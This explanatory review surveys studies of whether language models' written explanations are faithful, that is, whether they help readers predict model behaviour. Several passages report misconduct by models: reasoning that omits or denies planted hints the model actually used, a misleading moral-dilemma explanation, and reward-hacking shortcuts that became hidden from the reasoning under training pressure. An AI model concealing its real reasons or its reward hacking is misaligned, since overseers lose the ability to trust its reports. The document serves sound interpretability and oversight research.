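| Precision | GPT-3.5, explanation first | GPT-3.5, answer first | GPT-4, explanation first | GPT-4, answer first |
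|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Human preferences | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

So readers of the StrategyQA explanations predicted the model's answer incorrectly roughly one time in five. Having the model explain before answering brought no clear benefit, which surprised Chen and colleagues, since the model then has the explanation in its context when it answers.

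They call this precision low, but that depends on how well readers would have predicted the models' answers without an explanation, and the study did not measure this. The models answered 75.9% of the StrategyQA questions correctly. If the follow-up questions were about as hard, someone who knew all the right answers would have matched the models about three quarters of the time without reading any explanation.

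The test can at least detect very bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

The readers were Mechanical Turk workers who had answered at least 9 of 11 questions correctly in an entrance exam. Their agreement about what an explanation implied was still only moderate for StrategyQA (kappa = 0.50) and weak for the preference task (0.27). GPT-4 agreed with the workers about as well as they agreed with each other (0.49 and 0.30), so it replaced them as the reader for the preference task. This makes the 93.0% harder to interpret, because GPT-4 may fill gaps in its own explanations with the same judgement that produced the answers.

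Chen and colleagues also had people rate the explanations for plausibility, meaning factual correctness and coherence. Among four explanations of the same question, plausibility barely correlated with precision (0.01), whereas different raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at 0.39. They conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not help readers predict the model any better.

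The conclusion is reasonable, but 0.01 probably understates the link. With ten questions per explanation and 59% of them settled, each precision score comes from about six answers. If the true precision is 80%, the standard error is then

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 6) ≈ 0.16,

and noise of that size would hide much of any real correlation. The study rules out a strong link between plausibility and precision better than it rules out a modest one.

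### Adding the missing baseline

A study of much newer models reached a more favourable result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and measured predictions both with and without the explanation. Five other language models acted as readers. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

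NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the readers' accuracy and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If readers predict 70% of the answers correctly without the explanation and 80% with it, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%.

Mayne and colleagues drew the related questions from seven existing datasets instead of having a language model invent them. The datasets describe people such as heart patients, bank customers and employees who might quit. From these records they made 7,000 pairs, each containing two records that differed in at most two features. For example, a model might predict heart disease for one patient and then have to judge a second patient who differs only in age and cholesterol.

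Explanations helped readers predict every model, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Part of the gap between these NSG scores and 100% is unavoidable, because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently is not fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that the highest NSG any reader could reach was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, which scored 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the gap for both models.

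An explanation might help a reader predict the model just because it is a sensible argument for the answer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer.

| NSG, average of three models per family | Model's own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
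| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations helped readers more than an outsider's did in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But an outsider's explanations gave readers 88% to 95% of the same benefit, so most of what helped them did not require access to the model. It may have been enough to state why a typical language model would give that answer.

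The average also hides failures. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five readers to the wrong prediction. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and between about 6% and 9% for the commercial ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the stated principle, which implies that the model would let the car continue in both cases.

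The models did not generally conceal socially sensitive reasons, though this example suggests that they do. In an income-prediction task, misleading explanations were no more common when the related record differed in race, sex or age. They were 1.4 or 1.6 times as common when it differed in education (the paper gives both figures). The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they weighed a relevant feature than reporting their use of an improper one. Faithfulness was still lowest on the moral dilemmas, where NSG averaged 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for a diabetes dataset.

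### Human readers

The readers in that study were all language models, but Hong and Roth (2026) included people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. Their 28 participants saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then saw the explanation and guessed again.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a net gain of about 15 correct guesses out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase might have come from seeing the question a second time, since no group saw it twice without an explanation. But if explanations make people much more confident and hardly more accurate, they may do harm outside the laboratory, where users decide how much to rely on a model.

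Participants also wrote down their reasoning. In these notes, explanations helped mostly when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led participants away from a correct first guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

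Two language models did the same task and appeared to benefit far more from the explanations than people did. Average accuracy rose by about 31 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one. These gains are not comparable with the human ones, because the models could decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker model's accuracy was as low as 40.5% on a set of yes-or-no questions that was relatively easy for the stronger model. Random guessing would average 50%, which suggests that refusals counted as wrong answers. If so, an explanation that merely led the model to guess would have raised its score.

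The models' guesses also matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Favourable results with simulated readers, including those of Mayne and colleagues, therefore don't show that people would benefit equally. Hong and Roth studied explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3, all old by now, and newer models may write explanations that help people more.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

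Researchers can plant a cause for a model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a suggestion of a particular answer to the prompt. Models often switched to that answer, but their written reasoning left out the suggestion and used a selective reading of the evidence to justify the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question while demonstrably using it.

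Planting a hint in a question sets up a counterfactual test with one related question, the original without the hint. If the model's explanation gives only arguments about the subject, a reader will expect the same answer without the hint, and will be wrong whenever the hint changed the model's answer.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. In one version, a user describes a quarrel and adds an opinion about who was in the wrong. In the other, a multiple-choice question comes with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers sampled each model ten times with the hint and ten times without it to see when the hint made a difference. They then asked the model why it had given its answer.

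They also tried to train the models to explain themselves better. An investigating model had looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and found its causes by editing the prompts. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a small program could return. When the investigator renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. The Qwen models trained on more than 20,000 such findings about their own behaviour, none of which came from the hint experiments.

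The table shows how often a model named the hint as a cause.

| | Opinion decisive | Opinion made no difference | Exam hint decisive | Exam hint made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

Karvonen and colleagues write that models without this training almost never acknowledge the hint, which is true when the hint is the user's opinion. But when an exam hint determined the larger model's answer, the model acknowledged it 38% of the time, and it rarely cited an exam hint that had made no difference.

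Training made the larger model better at recognizing when a hint had affected its answer, though it also cited many hints that had not. The small model learned to cite hints almost regardless of their effect, and its explanations remained about as uninformative as before. In cases where the hint was decisive, the small model's rate of citing it rose from 1% to 84%, so a test limited to those cases would have wrongly suggested that the model had become honest about its reasons.

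Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, made predictability itself the goal of training. Their method works in four steps:

1. A model answers a question with a hint and the same question without it, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A second model reads the reasoning for the first version and predicts the answer to the other.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, for instance to state that the hint influenced it.
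4. The first model trains towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that did not.

Step 2 also penalises false confessions, because blaming a harmless hint leads to a wrong prediction. Hase and Potts scored the result with

G = √(share of decisive hints detected × share of harmless hints recognised as harmless),

which is close to zero for a model that blames every hint or none. For gpt-oss-120b, training raised the score by 35 points. When they used the method with varied follow-up questions in place of hints, the second model's accuracy rose by only 2 points. They had kept only questions on which the two models disagreed about the right answer, so these were hard to predict. Still, the gap suggests that it is much easier to teach a model to report one known kind of influence than to describe its reasoning in general. The improvement also failed to carry over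 to hints that argued *against* an answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. The model might have weighed the arguments it lists and also given some weight to the professor's opinion, which would make its explanation incomplete rather than false. This distinction matters for what researchers may conclude about the model's internal process, but it doesn't help a reader predict what the model will do without the hint.

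### Why better wording can leave faithfulness unchanged

A model learns to write explanations mainly from text in which people explain things to each other. Training on people's approval then rewards qualities they can see, such as clear language, correct facts and a convincing argument. They can't see from the text whether an explanation is faithful, so a model can improve on every visible quality without becoming more faithful.

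*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested explanations in which the model edits an input to show what change would have led it to a different answer. Researchers can check such an explanation by giving the model the edited input in a new conversation. When the prompt guided the model with rationales, the edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence that people consider important, but they changed the model's answer less often. The paper suggests that the model was reproducing the structure of the prompt rather than reporting its own decision process.

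*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) used this test earlier and reached the negative conclusion in its title. The newer study's results are more encouraging, since larger models more often produced edits that worked. Other tests don't show such a simple trend. Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness rose with size among the Qwen 3 models but not among commercial ones, and Hase and Potts found that larger models were no more faithful before training. Size may help a model locate the evidence it used without making it more likely to mention a hint.

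Training that puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative to a reader. Google examined a small training run of this kind in the safety card for the model discussed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of these shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

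Asking a model for an explanation can change how it behaves. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which asking for explanations made models less accurate. An explanation may therefore describe behavior that differs somewhat from what users see when they ask only for an answer.

### Who chooses the questions

Every score in these studies depends on which related questions people are asked. In Hong and Roth's experiment, people's accuracy without explanations was 36% for questions that reversed an assumption and 82% for questions that changed a word such as "all" to "some". Explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +6 points, far less than the 46-point gap between these question types.

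Chen and colleagues derived the questions from the explanation itself, so their test can miss causes that the explanation leaves out. If a model rejects a loan because of the applicant's age but its explanation mentions only income, the follow-up questions will be about income. A question in which only the age changes may never come up, and if it does, readers may decide that the explanation does not settle it, which removes it from the score. The explanation could reach high precision while omitting the decisive reason. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the related records without looking at the explanation, but their method suits tasks with a fixed list of features. Planted hints also avoid it, because the researchers already know which cause to test, but they cover only one artificial influence at a time.

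Some questions also test something other than the explanation. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example from the 2023 study in which a model compares weights to explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader who understands the method perfectly still needs to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

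Chen and colleagues think a model's users and developers should decide which questions matter to them. A hospital, for example, would ask about patients like its own. This makes the score more useful to the hospital, but the scores of two models tested on different questions can't be compared.

### How far readers differ

Readers also differ in what they take an explanation to imply. When asked whether a monkey would outlive a human, a model answered no and gave the average lifespans of both. Some of Chen and colleagues' annotators thought they could use this explanation to predict the model's answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, because the model evidently compares lifespans and they could supply the figures. Others pointed out that the explanation contains nothing about turtles or sharks.

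To reduce such differences, Chen and colleagues told readers to infer an answer only if the explanation logically implied it, and to fill any gaps with their own general knowledge. The kappas of 0.50 and 0.27 come from readers who had these instructions. Agreement would probably have been lower without them, and ordinary users of a model don't get them. Because readers fill gaps with their own knowledge, a model that is wrong about turtles can apply its stated method faithfully and still give an answer they did not expect, which lowers its precision.

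Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations from their trained models to simulated readers of varying ability, who had to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The explanations helped the weak readers but misled the strong ones. Strong readers could already predict a good deal from the conversation alone, and the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.
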